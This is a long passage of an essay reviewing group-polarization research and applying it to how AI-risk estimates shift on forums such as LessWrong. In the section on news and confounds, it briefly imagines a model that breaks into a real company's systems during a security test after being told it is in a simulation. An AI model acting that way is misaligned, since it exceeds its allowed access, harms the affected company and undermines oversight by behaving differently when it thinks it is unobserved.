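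Other researchers stopped participants from stating their positions. Clark, Crockett and Archer had groups discuss the good and bad points of each option without revealing the odds they would accept, and the shift was about as large as in ordinary discussion. Myers, Bach and Schreiber (1974) had people discuss the dilemmas before seeing the answer scale, and the participants' answers still differed from those of a control group. A listener could probably tell from the arguments who favoured the gamble, so these designs do not remove social comparison completely. But the results show that opinions can shift without anyone announcing a number, and the same may be true of forum discussions in which nobody mentions their p(doom).

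### Positions without arguments

If social comparison matters, people should also shift when they learn others' positions without hearing any arguments. They often do, although the size of the shift depends on the design. In experiments where participants answered, saw other people's answers and then answered again, several teams found no significant shift. According to Hale, others found a shift about half as large as the one discussion produces. Lamm and Myers suggested that people feel committed to a position they have declared, and that seeing a few numbers gives them no good excuse to change it.

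Myers and colleagues avoided this problem by not asking participants for a first answer. They showed people how a control group had answered the dilemmas, then compared the two groups. Those who had seen the answers gave more extreme ones, and in designs of this kind the difference was about as large as the shift after a discussion. In 1977 Myers showed these more extreme answers to new participants, who also gave more extreme answers than the control group, but no more extreme than the ones they had seen. If p(doom) estimates work like this, a newcomer who sees the regulars' estimates might move towards them or slightly past them, but estimates would not keep getting more extreme indefinitely as more newcomers joined.

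Defenders of persuasive-arguments theory responded to such findings by suggesting that people who learn that others hold a surprisingly extreme view may wonder why and think up the reasons themselves. Burnstein and Vinokur tested this in 1975 by showing people others' choices and then asking them either to write arguments about the dilemma or to work on an unrelated task. Only those who wrote arguments shifted. But Hale objects that the unrelated task may also have stopped people from thinking about the choices they had just seen, in which case neither process could have operated.

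Vinokur, Trope and Burnstein (1975) examined the arguments that people gave for their choices. About 70% of the arguments concerned the likely consequences of a choice, and fewer than 10% concerned the appeal of being bold or careful for its own sake. Arguments about consequences had a correlation of 0.63 with the shift, while the correlation for arguments about boldness or caution was 0.16 and not statistically significant. This favours the persuasive-arguments account, because if people shifted mainly to seem suitably bold, one might expect arguments about boldness to be common and to predict the shifts. However, people who want to match the group may still prefer to justify the change by talking about consequences.

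Hale suspected that people who find an answer scale confusing may use other people's answers as a guide to what the numbers mean. In a study by Reingen, 30% of participants could not tell which of two completed scales belonged to the bigger risk-taker. Hale gave choice dilemmas to 294 undergraduates, using either the traditional probability scale or a simpler one. Some also saw percentages that supposedly showed how earlier participants had answered. People given the more confusing traditional scale were influenced more by these percentages and less by the content of the dilemma.

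A p(doom) is also ambiguous, because people disagree about what counts as doom and over what period. Seeing other people's estimates may therefore influence people more than it would on a better-defined question. But when Hale had people discuss the dilemmas, the groups' decisions shifted only with the clearer scale, so ambiguity does not make every kind of shift larger.

In 1986 Daniel Isenberg published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of tests of both theories. It supported both processes, with larger effects on average for persuasive arguments. Textbooks have generally followed this judgement, and Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* cites Isenberg for the view that both theories have held up over time. Isenberg's finding conflicts with *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, in which Burnstein and Vinokur held that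 social comparison was neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. Myers's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that social comparison is not sufficient, unless the participants were silently supplying their own arguments.

Isenberg's comparison does not show how much each process contributes on a forum. The average effect of each influence depends partly on how strongly the experimenters manipulated it, and there is no obvious way to decide how many arguments equal learning one person's position. A site where people constantly posted their p(doom) and rarely explained it would presumably involve more social comparison than a site full of long technical posts.

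### Balanced arguments and biased readers

Silverthorne's participants hardly changed their opinions when they had equal numbers of arguments for each side. People who already have firm views may react differently, because they don't give both sides equal credit.

*Biased processing and opinion polarization* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) analysed an online experiment that Shamon and colleagues had run in Germany in 2017. The 1,078 participants stated their attitudes to six ways of generating electricity, such as coal, wind and solar power. Each then read seven arguments for and seven against one of them, rated how persuasive each argument was from 0 to 8, and stated their attitudes again. Participants tended to rate the arguments for their own side as more persuasive.

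This need not be irrational, since someone may hold a view because they had already found the arguments for it stronger. Either way, a balanced set of arguments has two opposing effects on a person who leans one way. They see more opposing arguments than they are used to, which moderates their view, but they also accept more of the arguments that support it, which makes it more extreme. Banisch and Shamon built both effects into a mathematical model and found that people become more moderate when their bias is below a certain threshold and more extreme when it is above it. When they fitted the model to the data, the bias was below the threshold for gas and biomass and above it for coal, solar power and both onshore and offshore wind.

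The threshold comes from the model, however, and Banisch and Shamon list the original experiment among the studies that found no evidence of attitudes becoming more extreme. The participants had volunteered for a survey panel, so they may not be typical of Germans. The ratings are direct evidence that people favour arguments for their own side, but the claim that a balanced set of arguments makes people's attitudes more extreme is less certain.

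If the bias were strong enough, a reading list with equally many arguments on each side could change a forum's average estimate. Suppose 80 of 100 readers are worried about AI and 20 are sceptical, and the list raises each worried reader's estimate by one percentage point and lowers each sceptic's by one. The average would rise by 0.6 points. On a forum with 80 sceptics and 20 worried readers, it would fall by the same amount.

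Mäs and Flache also tested their account of how groups split in an experiment with real people. Earlier experiments had often shown participants the opinions of both their own group and a rival group. Participants who then moved away from the rivals might have been avoiding people they disliked or following more extreme members of their own side. In a group-discussion experiment with 96 people, Mäs and Flache found that exchanging arguments could drive opinions apart without any such dislike. The sample is small, and its effective size is even smaller because people who talk to each other do not provide independent observations. The finding also concerns division within a group rather than a shift in its average opinion.

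### Discussions outside the laboratory

Most laboratory groups had to agree on an answer, but forum users don't. *Normative and Informational Influences in Online Political Discussions* (Price, Nir and Cappella, 2006) provides a closer comparison. It examines 60 online discussions in which ordinary American citizens talked about George W. Bush's and Al Gore's tax plans during the 2000 presidential campaign. Nobody voted or had to reach a consensus. The researchers recorded everything participants wrote and separated bare statements of preference from reasons. This let them compare the effect of hearing that people supported Bush's plan with the effect of hearing why.

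Price and colleagues found that the balance of argument in a group affected its members' opinions afterwards. The effect was mainly indirect. Other people's comments influenced what a participant said, which in turn influenced the participant's opinion. This would be consistent with Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, who attributed part of polarization to people repeatedly stating their own attitudes. The finding also suggests that a one-sided thread may affect the people who comment on it more than the much larger number who only read it. Some caution is sensible because participants in a live discussion influence each other, which makes it harder to separate the group's effect on a member from the member's effect on the group.

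Outside the laboratory, discussion does not always make groups more extreme. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2021), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather Than Polarization*, analysed a large field experiment in which Americans discussed government taxes and spending. The organisers assigned participants to groups at random, so the researchers could see how a group's make-up affected its members' opinions. Using a statistical method that separates real changes of mind from noise in survey answers, they found that people persuaded each other both in their general left-right outlook and on particular policies, but without the movement towards extremes that Sunstein (1999) had called a law in *The Law of Group Polarization*.

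This result is consistent with persuasive-arguments theory. Random assignment tends to produce groups with mixed opinions, whose members are likely to know different arguments and to raise some on each side. The new arguments are then less one-sided than in a group that already agrees. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* also reports a test of the special case in which groups are divided into two opposing halves. Forum users choose which site to read and which threads to open, so they are less likely than randomly assigned participants to encounter a mix of opinions.

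Organisers of public deliberations can also hand out balanced briefing materials, which should have a similar effect because they supply arguments the group would otherwise neglect. Randomly assigning people to groups can show how the mix of people matters, but testing the materials would require giving them to some groups and not others. Silverthorne's experiment gives some reason to expect that balanced materials would reduce a group's shift, though the bias that Banisch and Shamon measured suggests that the materials might have less effect on people with strong opinions.

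### From attitudes to probabilities

Most of these studies asked people what they would recommend or what they favoured, not how likely something was. It might be much easier to change someone's mind about whether a gamble is worth taking than about how likely it is to succeed.

There is some evidence that beliefs about facts shift too. Myers and Kaplan (1974) gave mock jurors evidence that made a defendant look either guilty or innocent. After discussion, the jurors' judgements moved further towards the verdict they had initially favoured. Guilt is a question of fact, although jurors also have to decide how certain they must be to convict.

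Studies that used probabilities directly are more relevant. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, includes a 1971 study in which Doise reanalysed data that Kogan and Wallach had published in 1966. People had estimated the likelihood of events or states of affairs from 0% to 100%, and their estimates became more extreme after discussion. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* summarises eleven experiments, most of them carried out in West Germany, on probability estimates, willingness to take risks and positions in negotiations. Almost all eleven showed group polarization, and together they supported persuasive arguments somewhat more than social comparison. Because only part of this research concerned probability estimates, the overall results are only loose evidence about them.

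Lamm and colleagues define the extremity of a position as its distance from the middle of the scale, which for a probability is 50%. A group that starts with an average of 70% becomes more extreme by moving towards 100%, and one that starts at 20% by moving towards zero. If discussion simply made probabilities more extreme, it would lower the AI safety leaders' mean estimate of 34%.

If the leaders hear mostly pro-risk arguments that are new to them, persuasive-arguments theory predicts instead that their estimates will rise towards 50%, which would make the group less extreme by Lamm and colleagues' definition. An experiment could test the two predictions against each other by taking people who think an event is unlikely and giving them mostly new arguments that it is more likely.

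A group's average can also become more extreme even when its members' positions become less extreme on average. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people who start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, an average of 1.5. If only the dissenter moves, from −2 to 0, the group's average rises to 2, but the members' average distance from the midpoint falls from 2.5 to 2. Lamm and colleagues thought that many of the published shifts came largely from minorities moving towards majorities, because the minorities heard more arguments for the majority's side, felt pressure to conform, or both. They also thought that arguments could push a majority further in its own direction, since one study had found that individuals' positions became more extreme as well.

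The same could happen on a forum, where the average p(doom) might rise because a few sceptics raised their estimates while the worried members kept theirs the same. The pressure to conform may be weaker on a forum than in the laboratory, because most of the experiments that Lamm and colleagues reviewed required the group to reach a unanimous answer. But that requirement does not explain the whole effect, because in three of the studies the shift remained when participants answered privately after the group decision.

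## Whether new arguments or repeated ones cause the shift

According to persuasive-arguments theory, an argument changes people's views only if it is new to them. Experiments showing that people shift after hearing arguments don't prove this, because hearing or making a familiar argument often enough might also persuade them. Whether novelty is required matters most for long-standing forum members, who have already seen most of the standard arguments about AI risk.

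### Arguments that are new and acceptable

Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, tried to separate an argument's validity, meaning whether people accept it, from its novelty, meaning how unlikely it is that someone has already considered it. They expected novelty to matter mainly for valid arguments, since even a new argument gives people no reason to change their minds if they reject it.

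Two studies used arguments that people had produced about choice dilemmas. In the first, participants found valid and novel arguments more persuasive than either valid but obvious ones or novel but invalid ones. In the second, people read samples of valid arguments, and their opinions moved in the direction that the novel arguments supported, rather than the direction that the obvious ones supported.

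The second study matters more because people can call an argument persuasive without being persuaded by it. It also shows what happens when people only read, as most forum users do. But an argument that few people think of may have other advantages, such as being cleverer or more surprising, that a validity rating might not capture. If the result carries over to forums, an outlandish new scenario for an AI catastrophe should have little effect on readers who find it implausible.

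### What groups talk about

A new argument can persuade the group only if someone mentions it. Stasser and Titus tested whether people do this. They had 228 students read about three invented candidates for student body president and then meet in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive items, four neutral and four negative. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative.

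In some groups, every member read all the items. In the others, each member read all four negative items about A but only two of the positive ones, and no two members read the same two. Together, the members still had every positive item about A. Stasser and Titus arranged the remaining items to make B look good to all four members, or to make B look good to two members and C look good to the other two.

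| What members read | Preferred A before | Preferred A after | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial profiles, all favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial profiles, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

If the groups with partial profiles had pooled what they knew, they should have chosen A about as often as the fully informed groups did. Only seven of the 38 chose A, and each of those seven started with at least two members who already preferred A. Stasser and Titus didn't record the discussions, but they asked members to list what they remembered before and after. After the discussion, members of the groups with partial profiles remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand, but no more of the information that only one member had started with.

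This suggests that people rarely raise new arguments, or that others forget them quickly. It doesn't show that new arguments fail to persuade. The fully informed groups are a bigger problem for the novelty account. By the logic of the seven-against-four example, people who all know the same arguments should keep their views, yet support for A rose from 67% to 85%. Some members may have gone along with the majority because the groups had to agree on a choice. Members had also forgotten much of what they had read, so a reminder may have worked like a new argument.

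Psychologists call the tendency to rely on what everyone already knows the common knowledge effect. Gigone and Hastie (1993) named it in *The Common Knowledge Effect*. They had groups of three judge students from short descriptions, to test whether information has more influence when more members know it before the discussion. Myers (2018) reviews this research in *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect* and concludes that it does, across different group sizes and discussion lengths.

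Disagreement weakens groups' tendency to favour information that everyone already knows. Myers describes a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which groups chose an airline pilot. Groups with at least one dissenter spent more time on information that not everyone knew, and made better decisions. Myers then ran two experiments in which members had partly conflicting interests. In one, 117 students in groups of three earned money if the group chose the correct option, but also if it chose the option they had been assigned to lean towards. Information was no less influential when only one member knew it than when everyone did.

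Forum members disagree, as the range of risk estimates among AI safety leaders shows, so the common knowledge effect may be weaker among them than among students with identical briefing packs. Writers also have a reason to look for new arguments, because readers are unlikely to upvote one they have already seen ten times. But newcomers will find it easier to restate a classic argument than to write an original one. It's hard to say which tendency is stronger without looking at the posts.

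### Stating a view repeatedly

People in a discussion usually speak most about the same topics they hear most about. Brauer and colleagues separated speaking from hearing. In their first study, 140 students formed 35 groups of four whose members broadly agreed on five political issues, such as health care and military spending. Each student met with others in pairs 15 times and had 30 seconds each time to give their view on an assigned issue. Under a fixed schedule, each student stated some views six times and others once or never. How often a student spoke about an issue was almost unrelated to how often they heard about it (a correlation of 0.06).

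The students then rated every issue on a 29-point scale, where the most extreme answers are 14 points from the middle. Each additional time they stated a view, their rating was 0.09 points further from the middle. Hearing one more statement added 0.05 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hearing from one more person added 0.21 points, which fell just short of statistical significance. Hearing an opinion from three people therefore seems to shift ratings more than hearing it three times from one person.

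These effects are small, but so was the total shift. Ratings on discussed issues ended up about 0.97 points more extreme than ratings on undiscussed ones, after adjusting for where they started. On average, students stated each view 2.6 times and heard about it from 1.4 other people. If the effects simply add up, speaking accounts for about 0.23 points of the difference and listening for about 0.29, which leaves almost half of it unexplained.

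Brauer and colleagues also examined what people said in 16 groups where repeated speaking had an especially large or small effect. The effect was larger in groups whose members reused each other's arguments more often, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlations with how often people repeated their own arguments (0.35) and with the number of different arguments (0.28) were too weak to be statistically significant in such a small sample. Choosing groups from the two extremes tends to inflate correlations, so 0.62 is probably too high.

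A second study tested reuse directly, with freer discussions in groups of three. In half of the groups, one member was secretly told to reuse the others' arguments. In the other half, all three were told to avoid doing so. Among the 44 groups analysed, each additional statement made a person's view 0.44 points more extreme with reuse and 0.14 points without it. The difference was only marginally significant until the researchers excluded one group, whose members had said at least 30 times that they knew nothing about an issue. Groups became more extreme overall, but those told to reuse arguments didn't shift reliably further than those told not to. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that speaking makes people's views more extreme, but weaker evidence that reusing arguments strengthens this effect.

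Brauer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people take reuse as a sign that their argument was a good one. They suggest this fits an expanded version of persuasive-arguments theory, in which people can be persuaded by their own arguments once others approve of them. On a forum, someone who posts an argument for a high p(doom) may get this kind of approval for years as other users quote it, link to it and build on it.

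### New and familiar information in an online chat

*Silent minority* (Prahl, Van Swol and Kolb, 2017) compared new and familiar information more directly. Participants gave their opinion of Donald Trump and read nine pieces of information about him, three favourable and six unfavourable. They then joined an online chat in which most people had a negative opinion of him. The other people in the chat, who were working for the researchers, discussed only information from the list with some participants and only information that was not on it with others.

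Prahl and colleagues found that new information had no more effect than repeated information, although it should have if new arguments cause the shift. Only participants in the minority became more extreme in their opinions, and only when the chat went over information they had just read.

Trump was an unusual topic, however. Most people already had a firm opinion of him and had heard a great deal about him, so an item missing from the list could still have been familiar to them. One chat about one politician is also a narrow basis for rejecting the theory. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that new arguments will change people's minds. A reader with settled views and the kind of bias that Banisch and Shamon measured may dismiss a new argument as easily as an old one.

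### How far the results agree

Most of these findings are compatible because they concern different steps. Vinokur and Burnstein showed what happens when people read a new argument, Stasser and Titus showed that people often leave such arguments unmentioned, and Brauer and colleagues showed that speaking affects the speaker. A forum might therefore shift newcomers' views through new arguments and its regular writers' views through repetition.

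The conflict between Vinokur and Burnstein's results and those of Prahl and colleagues is harder to explain, since both compared new material with familiar material. The most likely explanation is the difference in topic. Nobody has a long-held opinion about a fictional character's gamble, so a new consideration can make a large difference. If so, novel arguments about AI risk should matter most to people who have barely thought about the subject. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including whether participants could see what a majority thought, and nobody seems to have varied only how settled people's opinions were.

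### What each account predicts for a forum

Suppose a forum's pool contains 20 arguments, and each time a reader opens a post they meet one of them at random. The chance of missing a given argument is 19/20 each time, so after n exposures the expected share still unheard is

(19/20)ⁿ.

The reader hears about 13 new arguments in the first 20 exposures, which leaves 36% of the arguments unheard. The next 20 exposures add about five, leaving 13% unheard, and the 20 after that add fewer than two. If only new arguments change people's minds, newcomers' risk estimates should move most and veterans' should level off.

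The shift takes longer to level off if some arguments are much more popular than others. If five of the 20 arguments account for 80% of what readers meet, and the other 15 split the rest equally, a reader will still not have heard 44% of the pool after 40 exposures, or 20% after 100. Someone could spend years on a forum and know its popular arguments well, but still not have heard many of the less popular ones.

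Readers also don't accept every argument they read. *How opinions get more extreme in an age of information abundance* (2023) describes a model in which a simulated person repeatedly picks one of N arguments at random and is more likely to believe it if it fits their existing opinion. In a simplified version for a forum reader, suppose the pool has ten pro-risk and ten anti-risk arguments. The reader accepts a pro-risk argument the first time they read it, but has only a 50% chance of accepting an anti-risk argument each time they read it. They keep every argument they accept.

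After 20 exposures, the reader has accepted an average of 6.4 pro-risk arguments and 4.0 anti-risk ones, a lead of 2.4. After 100, the averages are 9.9 and 9.2, and the lead is only 0.7. If the reader's risk estimate depends on that lead, it will rise at first and then fall, even though the pool was balanced throughout. In the published model, the bias grows as the person's opinion hardens, which could keep them from accepting the later arguments.

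The repetition account instead predicts that people who post often will keep moving after they run out of new arguments, while people who only read will move less. In the experiments by Brauer and colleagues, people became more extreme on whichever side they already supported, so repeatedly arguing their case should make worried members more worried and sceptics more sceptical. The average risk estimate would rise only if worried members posted more than sceptics, or if posting affected them more strongly.

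| Member | If novelty drives the shift | If stating a view drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer who only reads | Moves most, towards the side with more new arguments | Moves little |
| Long-standing reader who never posts | Levels off | Moves little |
| Long-standing worried poster | Levels off | Estimate keeps rising |
| Long-standing sceptical poster | Levels off | Estimate keeps falling |

These predictions assume that the pool of arguments doesn't change. If writers add convincing new arguments faster than veterans can read them, veterans' risk estimates could keep shifting under the novelty account too. Evidence of a continued shift would therefore not settle whether new or repeated arguments cause it, unless the researcher also knew what the veterans had been reading.

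### A test that follows the same people

A good test would ask the same people for their risk estimates every three months for a year or two, always in the same words. Researchers could recruit some users at sign-up and others who have been members for years. With permission, they could also record which posts each person opened and what they wrote.

In every survey, participants would see a list of arguments on both sides and tick the ones they already knew. The list would include a few invented arguments to help catch people who tick everything. The researchers could then work out whether each argument in a post was new to the person who read it. Classifying the posts would be a large job, and the methods for counting arguments on forums would be relevant to it.

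For each person and each three-month period, the researchers could estimate

change in log-odds = a + bN + cR + dS.

N is the number of new pro-risk arguments the person read minus the number of new anti-risk ones. R is the same difference for arguments they already knew. S is the number of times they stated a pro-risk view minus the number of times they stated an anti-risk one. The term a covers anything that shifted everyone's estimates in that period. The novelty account predicts that b is positive and that c and d are close to zero, whereas the repetition account predicts that d is positive.

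Measuring shifts in log odds keeps changes in small probabilities from looking unimportant. A move from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds of catastrophe, while a move from 40% to 50% multiplies them by only 1.5.

Even this would leave the direction of cause unclear. People who have become more worried for another reason may read and write more alarming posts, which would make b and d positive without any persuasion. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing at random what people read. LessWrong already emails selected posts to subscribers, so volunteers could receive a similar email in one of two versions. One would contain arguments they had said they didn't know, and the other would restate arguments they did know in new words. Both versions would have the same balance between the two sides. The researchers could also ask a random half of each group to write a short statement of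 their own view every month.

### News and other confounds

News is the biggest problem for a test that uses only existing records. In the forums' early years, most discussion of AI risk had to rely on abstract reasoning about systems that nobody had built. Since 2023, much of what is new on the forums has been evidence about real systems. For example, an AI developer might report that one of its models broke into a real company's systems during a security test, after the testers told it that it was in a simulation.

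Such an event would be new to long-time members as well as newcomers. If long-time members' estimates then rose, a researcher who ignored the news might attribute the rise to repetition when new evidence had caused it. Active posters probably follow AI news most closely, so their estimates could keep moving even if writing had no effect on them. The term a removes the effect of news only if news moves everyone's estimates equally.

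People may draw different conclusions from the same event. Suppose a developer concludes that its model was reckless but did not try to hide what it did. One reader might raise their risk estimate because of the recklessness, while another might lower theirs because they had expected deception. Researchers could ask participants which recent events they had heard of and how each had affected their estimates. They could also survey people who follow AI news but don't use the forums, to see how much estimates move without forum discussion.

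Comparing veterans with newcomers has a further difficulty. If estimates rise steadily with length of membership, the cause could be time spent on the forum, general trends in the world, or differences between people who joined in different years. Records alone can't separate these three steady trends, because length of membership is just the current date minus the joining date. Assigning the emails at random avoids this problem, because both groups would have about the same mix of old and new members and would live through the same events.

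Because forum membership changes, it is essential to follow the same people over time. According to *2022 Survey Results*, surveys of LessWrong users found a mean age of 27 from 2009 to 2014 and 28 in 2016. If the same people had stayed and nobody had joined, the mean would have risen by seven years between 2009 and 2016. A change in the site's average p(doom) over such a period could therefore come almost entirely from people joining and leaving.

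Posting histories also leave out people who stay silent. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) reports a survey of 108 active members of political communities on Reddit. Of those who thought they were in the minority on a topic, 72.6% stayed silent. If sceptics on an AI safety forum do the same, the frequent posters will be mostly people who agree with the majority, plus a few unusually determined opponents. Any difference between posters and non-posters would then partly reflect who chooses to post.

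The estimates are noisy. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an EA Forum post, noticed that the probabilities they had given in two conversations about the arrival of transformative AI seemed uncharacteristically low. They had also felt uneasy about giving their real numbers in an earlier survey, in case the community looked weird, but gave them anyway. Wording also affects the estimates. On *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, another commenter first answered 2.5%, then changed it to 4% after reading a note that clarified the question. That raised the odds by a factor of about 1.6 without a new argument about AI. A change in a survey's wording between two years could easily have a larger effect than the one the researchers were looking for.

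### Whether anyone has run the test

Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks forum members' risk estimates alongside what they read and write. Some of the data may exist, because the LessWrong survey has at times included an ID that lets its organiser match a person's answers across years. The matched answers would show how people's answers changed, but not which arguments they had seen in between.

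The closest field study concerns American politics. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) placed 520 people in six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 issues over four weeks in the summer of 2024, and surveyed them before, during and after the discussions. Participants moved slightly to the left on average, the direction most of them already leaned. If stating views makes people more extreme, those who commented should have moved further than those who only read. Oswald and colleagues found no notable difference in how the two groups' opinions changed.

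Oswald and colleagues also offered members of two of the communities $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment. The payments made participation more even, but attitudes there didn't change significantly more than in the two communities that received neither payments nor reminders about civility. This counts somewhat against the repetition account, but there were only two communities in each condition, the payments had a limited effect on who commented, and four weeks is a short time. They also warn that political events outside the study could have caused the overall changes.

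Other researchers have measured how arguments about AI affect people's estimates over a much shorter period. Field examined how different safety arguments affected AI experts' views within a single survey. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 people across four polls gave their p(doom), read one of eleven arguments (including a control), rated how compelling it was and gave their p(doom) again. In the first poll, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them.

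That result conflicts with the assumption that hearing the case for danger must make people more worried. Some participants may have expected a stronger argument than the one they got, and others may have thought harder about the question the second time. Asking participants beforehand whether they already knew the argument would make this design a test of whether new arguments change estimates more than familiar ones, at least for changes that happen within minutes.

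*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys from a March 2026 event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Attendees answered the same questions before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded was 70% after the event. The second survey also included a question about how much attendees had previously heard about the arguments, from "nothing at all" to "expert level". If new arguments cause the shift, those who had heard least should have changed their estimates most. But the sample was small and everyone in it chose to attend, so even a clear pattern would be only suggestive, and changes measured the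 same evening may not last.

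## How a forum's stock of arguments becomes one-sided

Before an argument reaches a forum's readers, someone has to think of it, develop it and post it, and other users have to upvote it enough for people to notice. Small advantages multiply across these four steps. If pro-risk arguments were 1.5 times as likely as equally good anti-risk ones to get through each step, readers would see about five times as many of them (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). At 1.2 times per step, the ratio would be about two to one. Nobody seems to have measured the real ratios, but there is some evidence about which side each step favours, and not all of them favour the same side.

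### Who spends time looking

The forecaster Nuño Sempere put AI risk at around 10% and, in a 2023 essay, expressed unease about very high estimates, such as 80% by 2070. One of the main reasons was that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about advanced AI, and no community had spent as much time looking for counterarguments.

In a discussion quoted in the essay, members of Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, compare AI safety writers with Christian apologists. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it. Apologists have answers ready for all the common objections, while their opponents often don't know the apologists' best arguments, so apologists can sincerely feel that they are winning. The members also mention that defenders of evolution once had similar resources for answering creationists, so the side with more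 prepared arguments can also be right.

The imbalance probably begins with first reactions. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance below one in a million has little reason to spend years saying so, while someone who finds it frightening may make it their job. The forecasters thought this was more worrying when the people who left the discussion knew something relevant, like neuroscientists who doubted that bigger neural networks would be enough, or engineers who found progress slow. AI has advanced very quickly since 2023, so those doubts look weaker now, but people with stronger doubts may have left too.

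Sceptics who speak up tend to do so one at a time. Sempere paraphrases some worried people as saying that every newcomer rejects the theory for a different reason, and that they can convince each newcomer, but only by talking to them individually. A sceptic with one objection then faces someone who has already answered hundreds. If there are 20 independent objections, and each should still lower the odds of catastrophe by 5% after the best reply, together they should lower the odds by 64%. But each objection looks too small to matter when considered alone, and nobody has combined them.

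A commenter on the essay thought the effort spent on arguments against might be greater but shallower. People trying to win a conversation at work look for different arguments than people studying a question full-time. The commenter also argued that extra effort matters less as a field gets older, because the thousandth new argument is worth much less than the tenth.

To illustrate how much this could help, suppose that each side has 100 arguments to find, and that each person-year of work turns up 5% of those remaining. After 10 person-years the sceptics have found 40. After 100 person-years the worried side has found 99, so ten times the effort has produced only 2.5 times as many arguments. If the sceptics had put in 100 person-years and the worried side 1,000, both would have found nearly everything. The reply is weaker if new evidence keeps creating new arguments, as it does with AI,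 because the side with more people will usually find them first. And if sceptical effort really is shallow, the sceptics may be far from the point where more work turns up few new arguments.

### People who stop listening

The economist Philip Trammell describes how a debate can become one-sided even when everyone judges the arguments honestly. Noosphere89 (2025) posted a long extract from Trammell's essay on LessWrong, in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. In Trammell's model, people hear an unusual claim and a first round of arguments for it. Each person judges how compelling the round is, with a random error that averages zero. Those who find it too weak drop out. The others explain what still bothers them, hear a second round in reply, and so on.

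Trammell applies this to an argument made up of a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose the chain has five steps, 1,000 people hear the first one, and each step convinces 80% of those who hear it.

| Step | People who hear it | People who reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 |

After the fifth step, 328 of the 1,000 people accept the whole case and the other 672 have left. But 80% of the 410 who heard all five steps are believers, so they could truthfully say that most people who have really engaged with the arguments agree with them. They could also tell any sceptic that four out of five people who considered the step the sceptic rejected thought it was sound. If all 1,000 had heard all five steps and judged each independently, about two-thirds would still have rejected at least one.

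People who drop out at an early step also don't contribute their objections to later ones. In the full group, 200 people would have rejected step five, but only 82 of them are still there to object. A forum whose members had gone through this process would therefore have fewer objections to the later steps in its argument pool than a random audience would have produced. The same would happen in a community of sceptics with a long argument that AI is safe.

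It matters whether the case for AI risk is a chain. Many of its defenders think there are several independent ways for things to go badly, in which case rejecting one of them is no reason to leave. Sempere leaned towards thinking that several things must all go wrong. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the LessWrong post, suggested that instead of hearing the arguments in order, people might meet all of them at different rates and leave when they were generally fed up, but didn't think this changed much.

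Noosphere89 also quotes another user, 1a3orn, who suggested that a weak early step protects later ones from criticism. Advance-fee fraudsters are similarly said to send implausible emails on purpose, so that only gullible people reply. If step one in the table convinced 40% of people instead of 80%, only 41 objectors would reach step five. An abrasive leader could have the same effect by discouraging critics from reading further. 1a3orn thought belief systems could end up like this whatever their members intended.

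Raemon, who works on LessWrong, held back for a while from fully accepting the arguments for AI risk, since clever people can make a convincing case for something false. That changed over about four years, partly because critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, didn't seem to understand or address the main points in their replies. More recently, Raemon had seen critics address most of the real points, but had seen none whose arguments implied that AI wasn't extremely risky.

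Reading the critics is a sensible way to correct for the filter, so Raemon's experience is some evidence. But people who left at step two would be bad at criticising step five whether or not the conclusion was true. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but maintained that arguments can supply only a limited amount of evidence when selection is this strong. The post adds that in fields where a few very able people make most of the progress, a small group with an extreme view may be right about something that others can't follow, and that from outside it looks the same as a group that has fooled itself.

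### Writing a disagreement down

Some people who disagree stay on the forum but never publish their objections. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an EA Forum post, almost went unwritten for this reason. Its author kept hearing that Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good track record, thought this was wrong, wrote some notes about it and then did nothing with them. The author wrote the post only after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", which expressed near-certainty that everyone would soon die. The author thought this view was wrong and would be very damaging if the community adopted it. Extreme posts may therefore provoke some of their own opposition. If Yudkowsky's post had put the risk at 25%, the author would probably not have written a response.

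It can also be unclear which argument a critic should answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose opponents say their work will destroy the world, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or unifying text. They settled on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to such a text. A critic who answers one version of the case risks being told that the real argument is somewhere else, and answering every version takes far longer.

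Defenders have a similar difficulty, because there isn't a standard sceptical case. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a LessWrong post, sorts sceptics into groups with invented names such as "Fizzlers" and "How-skeptics". Most of the positions it lists reject one step of the usual case and accept the rest, which is roughly the answer Trammell's drop-outs would give if asked why they had left. The post is also an example of a forum user doing the collecting that Sempere thought nobody was doing, though listing positions falls far short of spending years developing them.

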